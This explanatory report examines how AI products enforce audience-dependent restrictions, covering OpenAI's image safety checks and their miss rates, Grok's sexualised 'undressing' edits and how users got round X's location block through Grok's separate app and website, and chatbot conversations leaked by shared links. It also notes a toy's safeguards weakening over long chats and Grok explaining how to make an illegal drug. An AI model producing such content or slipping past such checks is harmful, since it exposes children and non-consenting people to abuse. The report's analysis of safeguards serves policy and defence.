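Another remedy would be to require developers to state the end user's age group in a field sent with every request. This hypothetical design is similar to the age bracket that California's law will require devices to give to apps. For a children's toy, one declaration when the developer signs up might be enough, but a homework app with users aged 9 and 39 would need a value for each request. R.J. Cross of PIRG made a more modest request, telling Futurism that an AI company should at least have a list of everyone who wants to make a product for children.

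A required field would have helped most by making FoloToy choose an age group for Kumma, because the bear had no age setting. If the company had chosen "under 13", OpenAI could have refused the request under its own rule or applied stricter limits. A classifier could also have judged the question about knives properly, because it would have had the recipient's age group as well as the words.

Developers could still lie about their users' ages, and OpenAI's present ban on users under 13 would give them a reason to, because an honest toymaker would lose access to the models. Sellers already give contradictory ages. Daily Voice reported that in November 2026 child-safety groups found many Amazon listings that marketed AI toys for children as young as 3 but gave 16 to 18 in the age setting. A false age would at least be a specific claim that the provider could check against the toy's packaging,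 so it would be easier to act on than a breach of a general duty to keep minors safe. Providers would probably get more honest answers if they offered a version of the model suitable for young children.

The model would also have to respect the declared age for the whole conversation. Kumma's safeguards weakened over long exchanges, and an age field set to "under 13" throughout would not by itself prevent that.

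## Does the restriction hold when a chatbot calls an image generator?

In many AI products, a chat model handles the conversation and a separate image generator makes the pictures. The chat model sends the generator a description of the picture, along with any photo the user has uploaded, and the product shows the user the result. The description doesn't include who will see the picture, so the generator has that information only if the product adds it.

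Suppose the hospital's assistant asks an image generator for a realistic photograph of a deep surgical wound. The request would read the same whether the user was the nurse or a 15-year-old. The product could apply the adults-only rule before the call, either by refusing a teenager's request or by asking for a milder picture. It could also send the generator the user's age group in a separate field, like the one suggested for developers' requests, and have the generator's software enforce a different policy for each group. The software could then also check the finished picture against that group's policy, because an innocent-looking request can produce a graphic picture.

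### OpenAI's sequence of checks

OpenAI publishes a safety report, called a system card, with major versions of its image generator. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) came out on April 21, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* followed on September 8. The two versions handle a request in nearly the same way:

1. Before the request reaches the generator, an automated check refuses it if it violates OpenAI's policy. Version 2.0 used classifiers for this step, and version 2.5 uses language models.
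2. When the request reaches the image system, a separate safety model examines all the text and pictures in it. If any of them violates policy, the system does not generate an image. Version 2.5 also considers uploaded pictures and instructions together, since a harmless photo and a harmless-sounding instruction can add up to a malicious edit.
3. The generator makes the picture.
4. The safety model examines the finished picture and blocks it if it violates policy. Otherwise the user sees it.

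OpenAI tested version 2.0 with prompts designed to produce prohibited pictures, including violent and sexual ones. An AI grader judged each picture ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus. It then counted how many violating pictures the prompt and image checks would have caught. It ran the test in standard mode and in "thinking" mode, in which the system reasons and can search the web before making a picture.

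| Result | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Pictures that violated policy | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Violations caught by the prompt check | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Violations caught by the image check | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Violations caught by at least one check | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Violations missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
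| Missed violations as a share of all pictures | 0.9% | 0.8% |

Thinking mode produced far fewer violating pictures because OpenAI had trained it to turn prohibited requests into acceptable ones. The checks missed a larger share of the violations that remained, so the overall result was about the same. OpenAI ran the prompts more than once in thinking mode to collect enough violations to measure.

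In standard mode, checking the finished picture caught 129 violations that the prompt check had missed. The two checks made fairly independent mistakes. The prompt check missed 22.8% of the 685 violations and the image check missed 12.7%. If their mistakes were unrelated, both checks would have missed about 20 of the same violations (0.228 × 0.127 × 685), and the actual number was 27. In thinking mode, the same calculation gives 56, and the actual number was 58.

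A second check can therefore correct many of the first one's mistakes about content, but it cannot make up for information that neither receives. If neither check receives the viewer's age, both will pass a picture that is acceptable for adults, however accurately they detect gore.

Version 2.5 comes in two models, Sunburst and Flare. In a similar test, a violating picture would have reached the user for 1.09% of prompts with Sunburst and 1.41% with Flare, compared with 1.64% for version 2.0. For violence and gore, the rates were 0.64% with Sunburst and 1.93% with both Flare and version 2.0. None of these differences was statistically significant, so the results are stronger evidence that version 2.5 is at least as safe as version 2.0 than that it is safer. The rates would be lower in ordinary use because OpenAI chose prompts meant to elicit violating pictures. Automated grading may also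 have introduced errors.

These tests measured compliance with OpenAI's content policy, and OpenAI did not report separate results for adults and teenagers. A 99% success rate therefore doesn't show how often a teenager would receive a picture meant only for adults. To measure that, OpenAI could send the same borderline prompts from adult accounts, teen accounts and outside developers' software, then judge each picture by the rules for its intended viewer.

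### The user's age in the system cards

OpenAI was more explicit about young users in March 2025, when it released image generation in GPT-4o. Its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) lists "increased safeguards for minors" as a separate part of the design. OpenAI said it would use all its other checks to make image generation safer for users it believed might be under 18, try to stop them from making some kinds of age-inappropriate pictures, and give them extra protection from self-harm and extremist content.

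This was an audience-dependent rule applied to the image generator, although OpenAI didn't explain how the user's age reached each check or publish results for users under 18. The 2026 cards don't describe such a rule. They refer to "multiple evaluation stacks for higher-risk categories around minors", but "minors" could mean children in the pictures, children using the product, or both.

The system cards don't show whether the final image check uses the viewer's age. If only the chat model uses it, the model might send a prompt for a mild picture and get back a graphic one, with no later check to apply the teen rule. OpenAI may still have kept the protection, since ChatGPT's teen version may reduce graphic content and OpenAI could apply those limits to images without describing them in a system card.

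A system could avoid passing on the user's age by applying the teen rule to everyone. The 2025 tests give some idea of how many acceptable requests stricter limits might block. OpenAI compared its checks on prompts and finished pictures with a system that also let the chat model refuse requests. On 1,266 human-written prompts designed to test violent, abusive and hateful imagery, adding these refusals raised the share of safe outcomes from 91.4% to 95.2%. But the share of acceptable requests that the system did not refuse fell from 91.7% to 79.5%.

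On prompts meant to reflect real use, the second figure fell much less, from 99.6% to 99.3%. Safe outcomes also rose only slightly, from 92.9% to 93.2%. These figures concern refusals in general, and a teen policy could have a larger or smaller downside. Users such as a nurse who needs a realistic image of a wound would still lose out under a strict universal rule.

OpenAI says even less about requests from other companies' software. In 2025 it said that the chat model could refuse to start an image "in ChatGPT and the API", and that it scanned for child sexual abuse material in both. The card for version 2.0 doesn't cover API calls. The card for version 2.5 mentions the API and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, only in connection with watermarks. So developers can't learn from the cards whether their requests go through every check, or how to tell the generator that the eventual viewer is a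 child.

Checking images against the viewer's age would still let some harmful pictures through. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that people might bully someone with an image whose meaning only the target would understand. A picture of a particular cake or classroom could be cruel to one recipient but harmless to everyone else, including others of the same age.

### Grok's location block

In January 2026, people could reach the same kind of image tool through four versions of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI: its account on the social network X, a Grok feature inside X, the website Grok.com, and a separate phone app.

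Around December 29, 2025, X began letting users use Grok to edit pictures posted on the network. Many used it to make real people appear undressed. *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to depict children.

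Under the first limit, which began on January 9, Grok told most users on X that they needed a paid subscription to make or edit pictures. The separate Grok app still let people generate pictures without one, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026).

On January 14, X announced two further restrictions. The first was meant to stop the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, wherever the user was. The second was a geoblock that would stop users from generating images of real people in underwear and similar clothing "via the Grok account and in Grok in X" in places where this was illegal (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*). Matthews (2026) noted in the Washington Times that the announcement did not mention the separate Grok website.

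The next morning, the Associated Press found that free users could still edit pictures through a button on X, on Grok's website and in its app (Kurtenbach, 2026, *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal*). That afternoon, The Washington Times found that the button still worked for free users. Staff at The Verge could also still make undressing edits.

These tests provide stronger evidence about the paywall and the ban on edits than about the location block. The Associated Press, for example, used a free account in California to produce pictures of people in bikinis. X may not have considered such pictures illegal there, in which case a working location block would have allowed them. A proper test of the block would send the same request through the same product from a place where the picture was legal and a place where it was not.

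In *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026), the European nonprofit AI Forensics reports improvement on X but not elsewhere. About half of the pictures in a sample of 20,000 from the Grok account in late December and on January 1 showed people in minimal clothing. By January 13 and 14, the share was below 10%. X announced the location block late on January 14, so earlier measures probably account for most of that decline. Grok's website and app could still produce much more explicit pictures than Grok on X, including full nudity.

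AI Forensics also examined 2,000 user conversations on January 19. Euronews (2026) reported that an "overwhelming" majority contained nudity or sexual activity. So people could still make such material, but this result isn't an estimate of how often Grok users in general did so.

### A rule attached to one route

The limits X had announced for its own platform were easy to avoid because X and the separate Grok products linked to each other. According to the Amsterdam District Court's ruling, *Vonnis in kort geding van 26 maart 2026* (2026), an edit button beside pictures on X sent users to Grok's app or website, and a share button there let them post the edited picture back on X.

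Journalists at the Guardian made sexualised clips of real women and posted them on X, where other users could see them. Diciu reported that the clips came from Grok's separate app. Even a perfect block on the Grok account would therefore not have stopped them.

xAI later argued in the Dutch case that it could not stop all abuse and should not pay penalties for malicious users' actions, according to Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI generated undressing images* (2026). The first part is reasonable as a description of filters. OpenAI's checks also missed some violating pictures. But leaving a product outside a rule is a different problem from making an occasional mistake while applying it. Suppose a filter stops 99% of prohibited requests, but a tenth of those requests go through a product without the filter. About 10.9% would succeed (0.9 × 1% + 10%), and the share would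 rise as people learned which product to use. These numbers are invented, but they show why improving the filter on X would have done little about the separate app.

xAI did extend its restrictions. Its lawyers said in March that, since at least January 20, strong safeguards against images of real people in revealing clothing had applied worldwide to the Grok account, the feature inside X and Grok.com. If so, xAI had replaced much of the location-based rule with a simpler universal one. The court asked why the safeguards apparently did not also cover the separate app.

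The court also doubted that the safeguards worked where xAI said they applied. Offlimits, the Dutch nonprofit against online sexual abuse that brought the case, showed that on March 9 it could still use Grok to make a sexualised video from a photograph of a real person, and that Grok did not check whether the person had consented. Malwarebytes' *Grok continues producing sexualized images after promised fixes* (2026) describes an earlier Reuters retest in which nine reporters ran dozens of prompts after X announced its limits, and Grok still produced sexualised images.

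On March 26, the Amsterdam District Court ordered xAI to stop generating and distributing sexualised images of people living in the Netherlands without their explicit consent. It also prohibited material that Dutch law classifies as child sexual abuse material, and barred X from offering Grok on its network while the violations continued. The penalty was €100,000 a day, up to €10 million (Golunova, 2026, *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes*). Although users write the prompts, the court held that X and xAI must prevent unlawful results because the companies control what Grok can do.

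IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reported in June that xAI's own platform still hosted such deepfakes. The platform hid the pictures' dates, so their presence doesn't show that Grok could still make new ones.

British law had a gap similar to the one in X's rule. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on January 12 because people were sharing the images there. But Ofcom (2026) said on February 3 that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the separate Grok service. The Online Safety Act generally didn't cover pictures a chatbot made in a private exchange without searching the internet, unless they were pornographic or users could share them with others on the service. Ofcom could examine how X handled a picture after someone posted it, but had much less power over the service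 that made it.

On January 26, the European Commission began investigating the risks of adding Grok to X. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) finds that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, and argues that they should have because Grok was either part of X or closely related to it. The Commission had not reached a decision by December 3, 2026.

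The most direct remedy is to enforce the rule at the image generator, so that a request gets the same check whichever product sends it. This works well for a universal ban because the generator needs no information about the user. For a location-based rule, every product would also have to send a reliable location, and the generator would have to refuse requests that lacked one. Otherwise, users could get around the rule through a new app or button that doesn't send a location.

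### Whose location matters

Even if X had covered every route, its location block would have tested the wrong person in many cases. Three people's locations can matter to whether an image is lawful:

| Person | Why their location matters | Did X's announced block test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Requester | Local law may prohibit making the picture | Yes, in the products it covered |
| Viewer | Local law may prohibit sharing or showing the picture there | No |
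| Person pictured | A court may protect people who live in its country | No |

Suppose someone in a country that permits these images asks Grok to make one of a woman living in the Netherlands, then posts it on X, where people in Britain can see it. The block would allow the request based on the requester's location, but the picture could still violate the Dutch order and expose British viewers to illegal content. In contextual integrity terms, X checked neither the recipient nor the subject.

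X could address the viewer's location separately because it runs the network that displays the picture. Ofcom said its task was to judge whether services protect people in the UK from content that is illegal there, which depends on where the viewer is. NEN's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* noted that platforms can do this without hiding the content from users in other countries. To do this, X would have to recognise the restricted picture and estimate where each viewer was.

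A check at the time of viewing can also have gaps. During its investigation, Ofcom found that X's age checks had, under certain conditions, given access to pornography to accounts whose holders had not proved they were adults. The problem was not directly related to the reports about Grok, and X fixed it after Ofcom raised it. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), Ofcom then narrowed the case in October to X's duties on illegal content. The case was still open at that point.

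It is harder to tell where the person in a picture lives than whether they are a child. In 2025, OpenAI used close to 4,000 images to test a classifier that judged whether an uploaded photo showed a realistic adult or child. It recognised 97% of the photos of children, but about a fifth of the photos it labelled as showing a child did not show one. OpenAI had tuned it to treat doubtful cases as children. No comparable classifier could reliably determine a person's country of residence from their face, and a photograph doesn't show whether its subject has agreed to an edit.

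The Dutch order therefore has effects well beyond the Netherlands. It formally protects Dutch residents, but Offlimits (2026), which was on the winning side, argues that xAI must stop offering the undressing function everywhere because Grok doesn't check where the people in its pictures live. The argument is persuasive in practical terms. xAI could hardly comply by blocking requests from the Netherlands, since someone in another country could upload a Dutch resident's photo.

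Fictional people raise a different difficulty because they don't live anywhere. Jahangir reports that the court limited part of its order against X's American company because it lacked jurisdiction over harm outside the Netherlands from generated images of people who don't exist. For prohibited material involving fictional children, the court had to rely on where companies made or distributed the images.

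A worldwide ban on undressing real people without consent avoids most of these problems. A generator that can't verify consent would also have to refuse adults who wanted to edit their own photos this way. But the alternative is to rely on the requester's location, which doesn't show whether the person pictured agreed. The EU has moved toward a universal rule within its territory, with a ban on AI "nudification" tools that took effect in early December 2026. Vergnolle questions whether a new ban will help more than vigorously enforcing the existing rules.

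## What happens when an output is passed on by a shared link?

A user can pass on a picture or document made by an AI system with a share button. The button creates a web page that holds a copy of the material, and the user sends the page's address to whoever should see it. Opening the link does not repeat earlier checks, such as a hospital's check that a nurse may read a patient's record or an image generator's check that its user is an adult.

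### How a shared link works

Nolan (2026), in *A trove of users’ seemingly private conversations with Anthropic’s Claude AI chatbot*, describes the design that Claude and most of its competitors use:

1. The user presses "share", and the service saves a snapshot of the conversation.
2. The service puts the snapshot at its own web address, which outsiders can't realistically guess.
3. The user sends the address to one person or a small group.
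4. Anyone who opens the address receives the snapshot.

When someone opens a shared link, the service looks up the address without checking who they are, so anyone who obtains the link can see the output, whatever their age or job.

The addresses of shared links get out because people forward or post them, not because someone guesses them. If each address contained 100 random bits and a billion links were live, a program trying a billion addresses a second would still need about 40,000 years, on average, to find one.

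A link can also reveal more than the sender intended. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Shared Links FAQ*, a link made from the top of a chat includes every earlier prompt and response, while a link made from a single response can include only that response. If the hospital's assistant worked this way, a nurse who wanted to share only the finished guide might also share the exchange in which the assistant retrieved the patient's history. ChatGPT leaves the sender's name off the shared page by default, but names in the conversation remain.

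### ChatGPT conversations in Google's results

In July 2025, a reporter searched Google for part of the address common to all shared ChatGPT links. The search returned nearly 4,500 conversations, according to Fast Company's *Google could be reading your ChatGPT conversations. Concerned?* Many contained nothing personal, but in others people discussed addiction, physical abuse or their mental health. Fast Company suggested that users had made the links to send to a friend or keep for later.

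A shared ChatGPT conversation could appear in web searches only if the user also ticked a checkbox labelled "Make this chat discoverable" when creating the link. The explanation of what the checkbox did was in smaller, greyer text below it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is removing ChatGPT conversations from Google*.

Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, at first defended the labelling as "sufficiently clear". OpenAI removed the option within days. Stuckey called it a "short-lived experiment" that had created too many chances for people to share things by accident (Morris, 2025, *OpenAI will no longer let ChatGPT conversations be discoverable on Google*).

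The first defence had some merit, since nobody had broken into anything and users had ticked the box themselves. But the word "discoverable" doesn't specify who can find the chat, and a person making a link for a friend wants the friend to find it. The intimate content of the chats suggests that some users misunderstood the box, but not how many.

Other counts were much larger because they measured different things. A Google search shows only some of the pages that Google has indexed, and Fast Company warned that its figure was probably incomplete. 404 Media's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google* describes a researcher's scraped dataset of chats that users had shared and Google had indexed. Digital Digging's *ChatGPT Confessions gone?* (2025) reported that nearly 50,000 chats had disappeared from Google's index in one day, but that 110,000 were still in the Wayback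 Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of saved web pages. These groups probably overlap, so adding them would count some chats twice.

The archived copies also limited what OpenAI could undo. It asked Google to remove the chats and added instructions to the pages telling search engines not to list them. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, the Internet Archive said OpenAI had not asked it to remove anything. 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats* later reported that the archive held more than 130,000 chats from several chatbots.

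### Grok and Claude

The next case was larger, and users had no checkbox to tick. *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk's Grok AI chatbot* (Nolan, 2025) reported, after Forbes broke the story, that search engines listed more than 370,000 Grok conversations in August 2025. When someone pressed "share", Grok published the link on its own website and left it open to search engines without warning the user. The chats included medical questions and at least one password. In another chat, Grok explained how to make an illegal drug, so an answer that nobody should have received was publicly available.

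ChatGPT had close to 700 million weekly users, far more than Grok, yet the largest count of its indexed chats was about 100,000. The checkbox probably kept most shared ChatGPT conversations out of search results, even if it confused some of the people who ticked it.

In July 2026, Reddit users found a search phrase that brought up a long list of shared Claude conversations. According to Search Engine Journal's *Indexed Claude Chats Show Why Disallow Is Not Noindex*, TechCrunch found medical material, internal company documents, and files with the names and phone numbers of primary-school children. Anthropic replied that it gives search engines no list of shared chats, and that a link appears in results only if someone posts it where a search engine's crawler (a program that collects web pages) can find it. It had given much the same explanation for an earlier case, according to MediaPost's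 *Google Responds To Reports That AI Chats Leak Into Search*.

Anthropic had instructions to keep these pages out of search results, but two of them conflicted when Search Engine Journal checked on July 27. One, in a file called robots.txt, was for crawlers not to open shared chats. The other, a "noindex" instruction on each chat page, was for search engines not to list the page. Google's crawler followed the first, so it never opened the pages or read the second. Google could still list the address of a page if it found a link on another website. Removing the robots.txt block would have let the noindex instruction work. It is unclear whether both instructions were already in place when Google first found the links.

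A restriction can evidently be correct, machine-readable and attached to the right page, yet have no effect because another rule stops the receiving software from reading it.

The conversations soon disappeared from that Google search, but Nolan found that many of the links still worked. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Think before you link* noted that a Google search still returned Claude's artifacts, the documents and small apps that people make with it, after the chats had gone. Axios found business plans and planning documents for a clinical trial among the searchable artifacts (*Users' Claude creations are showing up in Google search*, 2026).

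Users who shared a Claude chat saw a notice that "anyone with the link" could view it, but TechSpot pointed out that the notice did not clearly mention search engines. A better notice would help the person sharing the chat but would do little to stop a recipient from forwarding the link. Search engines made these leaks easy to find and count, but an output could reach the 15-year-old in the wound-care example through a single forwarded message.

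### Opening a shared chat from a teen account

Anyone who has a link from a personal ChatGPT account can view the conversation, according to OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*. The company's help pages on sharing, age prediction and parental controls describe no exception for a teenager who opens an adult's chat. None of the 11 settings that parents can manage, as listed in OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, concerns shared links. A parent can turn off image generation, for example, but a teenager might still open a link to pictures an adult generated.

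OpenAI may filter shared chats for teen accounts without documenting it, but any such filter would work only if the teenager were signed in. OpenAI lets people report a shared chat without signing in, which suggests that they can also read one signed out.

Google does not let users under 18 continue a shared chat with its chatbot, Gemini, but according to its help page, anyone with the link can read the chat. The age limit therefore keeps these users from getting new answers in the chat, but they can still see the existing ones, including any graphic pictures.

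### Ways to control who opens a link

A service could restrict its links in several ways. The table applies them to the wound-care guide and three readers who should not see all of it. The second reader is an adult nurse who works at the hospital but does not treat this patient.

| Design | 15-year-old | Nurse on another ward | Outsider's summarising agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open link | Everything | Everything | Everything |
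| Sign-in with any account | Everything | Everything | Everything, if it has an account |
| Sign-in with a hospital account | Nothing | Everything | Nothing |
| Link bound to the care team's accounts | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Open link that expires or that the nurse can revoke | Everything until the link ends | Everything until the link ends | Everything until the link ends |
| Fresh check of each part at opening | Text without the pictures or the passage | Everything except the passage | Text without the passage; pictures only if its user is a verified adult |

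**Requiring sign-in** with any account excludes very few people, since a teenager can create one in a minute. It mainly gives the service a user to check. Sign-in excludes more people when an employer controls the accounts. OpenAI's business, education and healthcare workspaces already limit links to members of the same workspace, and outsiders who try to open an Enterprise link get an error message, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Shared Links FAQ (Enterprise Version)*.

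However, far more people belong to a hospital than to one patient's care team. Workspace links can also include messages added after sharing. If the nurse later asked about a second patient in the same chat, colleagues with the link might see that too. The Enterprise FAQ instead describes a fixed snapshot, so the behaviour may depend on the plan.

With **named accounts**, the sender lists the people who may open the page and the service checks each visitor's account against the list, so forwarding the link doesn't give anyone else access. ChatGPT's shared links don't offer this. Google offers something similar for Gems, customised versions of Gemini, which a user can share with others as viewers or editors. But editors can share a Gem further, as Google's *Share a Gem from Gemini Apps* explains, so the original sender doesn't fully control the list.

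Limiting the wound-care guide's link to a list of the care team would satisfy both rules, assuming everyone on the list is an adult. It would also keep the pictures from all other adults, although the rule on gore allows adults to see them. A nurse who moves to another ward would keep access until somebody edits the list.

**Expiry and revocation** limit how long a mistake lasts but don't distinguish between readers. Gemini deletes public links after six months by default, but the 15-year-old could open the guide on the first afternoon. ChatGPT's links have no expiry setting. Users can delete them, but the nurse would first have to realise that the link had reached the wrong person.

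Revoking a shared link can also leave copies and related pages accessible. When someone continues a shared ChatGPT conversation, ChatGPT saves a private copy in that person's account, and deleting the link doesn't remove that copy. Claude users have to unshare a chat and unpublish its artifacts separately. If an organisation switches off Gemini's link sharing, existing links keep working until someone deletes them, according to Google's *Turn Conversation sharing on or off*.

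**A fresh check at opening.** This design applies the rule to the actual recipient. For the guide, it would work as follows:

1. The link page stores the pictures and the patient's passage separately, each with its own rule.
2. A visitor signs in or supplies some other evidence of age and identity.
3. The service checks the visitor's age for the pictures, and checks with the hospital whether the visitor is on the care team at that moment.
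4. The service sends only the parts that the visitor may see, and repeats the check at the next visit.

This design handles both rules better than any other in the table. A nurse who changed wards yesterday would lose access to the passage today without anyone editing a list, and a colleague elsewhere in the hospital could still use the pictures.

It also needs the most information. The passage must reach the page with its care-team rule attached, and the service must have accurate evidence about the visitor. At the error rate reported for ChatGPT's age prediction, about one minor in eight would still get the pictures. Readers would also have to identify themselves to open a page, which would let the service record who had read about which illness. A sensible version would require identification only when a page contains restricted material, so people could still open a shared recipe anonymously.

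### Screenshots and downloads

These designs all control access to a page, but not what an authorised reader does with the material once it is on their screen. A doctor on the care team could pass the strictest check, take a screenshot of the guide and post it in a group chat, where the 15-year-old sees both the pictures and the passage. Viewing the screenshot doesn't load the link page, so the page can't check who is looking, and revoking the link has no effect on the screenshot.

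Downloads have the same result. Gemini's shared chats let readers download the images the sender uploaded. A service could remove the download button and block screenshots in its own app, but a reader could still photograph the screen with another phone.

Checking who is opening a link is still worthwhile because many leaks are accidents. The people in the ChatGPT and Claude cases mostly seem to have trusted a link too much, and a sign-in requirement would have stopped strangers from reading their chats through Google. An authorised reader would have to act deliberately to get the guide past a named-account link, whereas a careless forward is enough to leak it through an open link.

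Strict access rules on links can also push people toward worse ways of sharing. OpenAI introduced shared links as a replacement for the "old and burdensome method of sharing screenshots". If opening a link is more trouble than taking a screenshot, a busy nurse will probably send the screenshot, which nobody can revoke. The restriction can then survive only if it is in the image itself or in the file's metadata, and uploading a file often strips its metadata.

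## Can metadata in a file carry the restriction?

Metadata is information stored in a file alongside its main content, such as when and where a photo was taken. An image generator could write "adults only" into a picture's metadata, where any program that later opened the file could read it. Unlike the access rules on a shared link, this label could go wherever the file goes. But for the restriction to work, every program along the way would have to keep the label, and the last one would have to act on it.

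The main standard for this kind of metadata is Content Credentials, published by the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose steering committee includes Google, Meta and Microsoft. Content Credentials record a file's origin and edit history. They have no standard field for who may see the file.

### How Content Credentials work

C2PA (2026) describes the format in version 2.3 of its specification. For one of the pictures in the wound-care guide, it would work like this:

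1. The image generator's software writes assertions, which are separate statements about the file. One might record that an AI system made the picture, and another might hold a thumbnail.
2. The software computes a hash of the picture, a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the data. It stores the hash in another assertion, which ties the record to this exact file.
3. It lists the assertions in a claim and signs the claim with a private key. A certificate identifies the key's owner.
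4. It packs the assertions, claim and signature into a manifest, and embeds the manifest in the file.
5. If someone edits the picture with software that supports the standard, that software adds a manifest of its own, which refers to the earlier one. The file then contains a chain of edits going back to its creation.

A program checks the file by verifying the signature and certificate, then recomputing the hashes. If everything matches, the check shows that a particular signer made these statements about this file, and that nobody has changed the statements or the protected data since. It can't show that the statements are true. As *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) notes, it also can't reveal events that nobody recorded.

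*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a critique of the standard, points out that the check ignores changes inside an "exclusion range", which can include other metadata. Someone might therefore be able to change an age label in an ordinary metadata field without invalidating the credentials. The label would be safer in a signed assertion.

Even then, someone could delete the whole manifest and sign a new one that marked the picture as suitable for all ages. The new hashes would match, so the only clue would be the different signer. To catch this, a program would have to check both that the signature was valid and that it trusted the signer to set age limits.

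### A custom audience label

Organisations can define their own assertions without C2PA's approval, using names that begin with their internet domain. A hospital could create one called `org.examplehospital.audience` and give it the value "adults only" or "care team only".

When software combines several files, the new file can keep the manifest of each original. In the wound-care guide, the pictures could keep their adults-only label and the patient's passage could keep its care-team label after the assistant had put them in one document. Version 2.3 of the C2PA format also extended manifests to plain text documents, according to C2PA's February 2026 announcement. But if an agent summarised the passage, the summary would have no label unless the agent's software wrote one.

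The standard would not make anyone obey the label. Software not programmed to handle the label could confirm that nobody had altered it, but would not act on it. The hospital could program its own systems to follow the label and require its suppliers by contract to do the same, but a social network that received the file would have no such duty.

C2PA has already moved one kind of permission out of its standard, handing it to a separate group concerned with identity, authorship and ownership. Earlier versions let creators state in assertions whether others might use a file for data mining or AI training. Like an audience label, these assertions stated what people could do with a file rather than how it was made. Rosenthol (2024), of Adobe, told a web standards mailing list that everything remained the same technically, although the assertions' labels lost their "c2pa" prefix. The Content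 Authenticity Initiative's *Writing assertions and actions*, a guide for developers, lists the replacements.

In January 2026, an EU consultation referred to these as C2PA assertions. C2PA replied that its specification had no standard assertion for data mining or digital rights management and that both were out of scope, though others could add them. An audience rule closely resembles digital rights management, so C2PA would probably leave it to others too. In April, the next version, 2.4, added a dedicated field for disclosing AI use, according to Billo's *Platform AI labeling in 2026* (2026), but such a field again describes how a file was made.

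A later editor could also remove an audience label legitimately. The specification lets software delete most assertions from a file when it uses the file as an ingredient in a new one. It protects the record of edits and the hashes that tie a manifest to its content, but not custom assertions. The software must record the deletion and name the deleted assertion. A program could therefore refuse any file whose audience label had been deleted, but only if someone had programmed it to check for such deletions.

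Nobody can update an assertion after it is signed, so a care-team label would have to refer to the team rather than list its members, and software would have to get the current list from the hospital. Listing a patient's carers could also reveal something private, because anyone with the file could read the label.

Metadata also doesn't lock the file, so an ordinary image viewer would open the picture whatever its label. To prevent that, the hospital would have to encrypt the file and give the key only to permitted readers, which is a different and much more demanding system.

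### PICS and the browser filter

In the mid-1990s, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, developed the Platform for Internet Content Selection (PICS), a system of labels for filtering web pages by audience. It was meant to let parents block some pages without governments having to ban them.

Resnick and Miller (1996), in *PICS*, proposed controlling what people receive instead of what others may distribute. They argued that whether material is appropriate depends on the supervisor, the recipient and the context. A page might suit a 15-year-old but not an 8-year-old, or be fine at home but not at school. This is close to the idea of a rule that depends on the recipient and the setting as well as the content. A browser filter applied it as follows:

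1. A publisher or an outside rating service scored a page in several categories. One label in the article gave a page 3 for language, 2 for sex and 0 for violence.
2. The browser found the label in the page's code, received it from the website's server, or looked it up in a separate database.
3. A parent had already set the highest permitted score for each category.
4. If the page exceeded any of these limits, the browser blocked it.

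A PICS label usually described the content, and the browser's settings determined who could see it. For gore, this is a better design than a fixed "adults only" label because families and countries can apply different age limits to the same score. It would not work for the patient's passage because a score for language or violence doesn't indicate who belongs to a care team. PICS labels could also include a hash of the page and a digital signature, so what happened next was not due to a lack of these features.

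Browser makers adopted PICS quickly. Microsoft supported it from Internet Explorer 3, and Netscape included it in version 4.5. In March 1996, Tim Berners-Lee, the web's inventor, predicted that most access controls would be built on PICS within 12 months, MIT News reported.

Few websites added labels, however. The Internet Content Rating Association (ICRA) ran one of the main labelling schemes, and its staff used to say that its database held about 100,000 sites. Archer (2009), who had worked at ICRA for more than eight years, doubted in *ICRAfail* that even 10,000 ever carried a label. Most of ICRA's member companies never labelled their sites, and very few parents set up their browsers to read the labels.

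The filter had no good way to treat an unlabelled page. Suppose, using invented figures, that 60% of adults-only pages are labelled as such and harmless pages have no label. If the filter allows unlabelled pages, 40% of the adult pages get through. If it blocks them, it blocks every page. Blocking unlabelled pages becomes practical only when nearly all harmless pages have labels too, and their owners had little reason to add them while so few people used the filters.

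Content Credentials have the same problem. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) argues that deterring people from removing the metadata would require treating files without it as suspicious, which makes sense only if both authentic and AI-made files normally carry it.

ICRA had other difficulties that a better-funded project might have avoided. Its own filter asked parents to decide on 46 kinds of content, and it caused software conflicts so serious that some users had to reformat their hard drives. Other problems were harder to fix. The UK Home Office, for example, had one label for its whole website, which included a page on public attitudes to drugs that quoted people swearing. It could not truthfully mark the site as free of swearing, but marking the whole site as containing swearing would have been misleading.

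Dishonest labels turned out to be rare. Archer attributes this to adult sites not wanting child visitors and family sites not wanting to look like adult ones. This is encouraging for age labels on AI outputs, as long as the company applying the label has nothing to lose by labeling honestly. A toymaker whose model provider bans child users would have a reason to mislabel its outputs.

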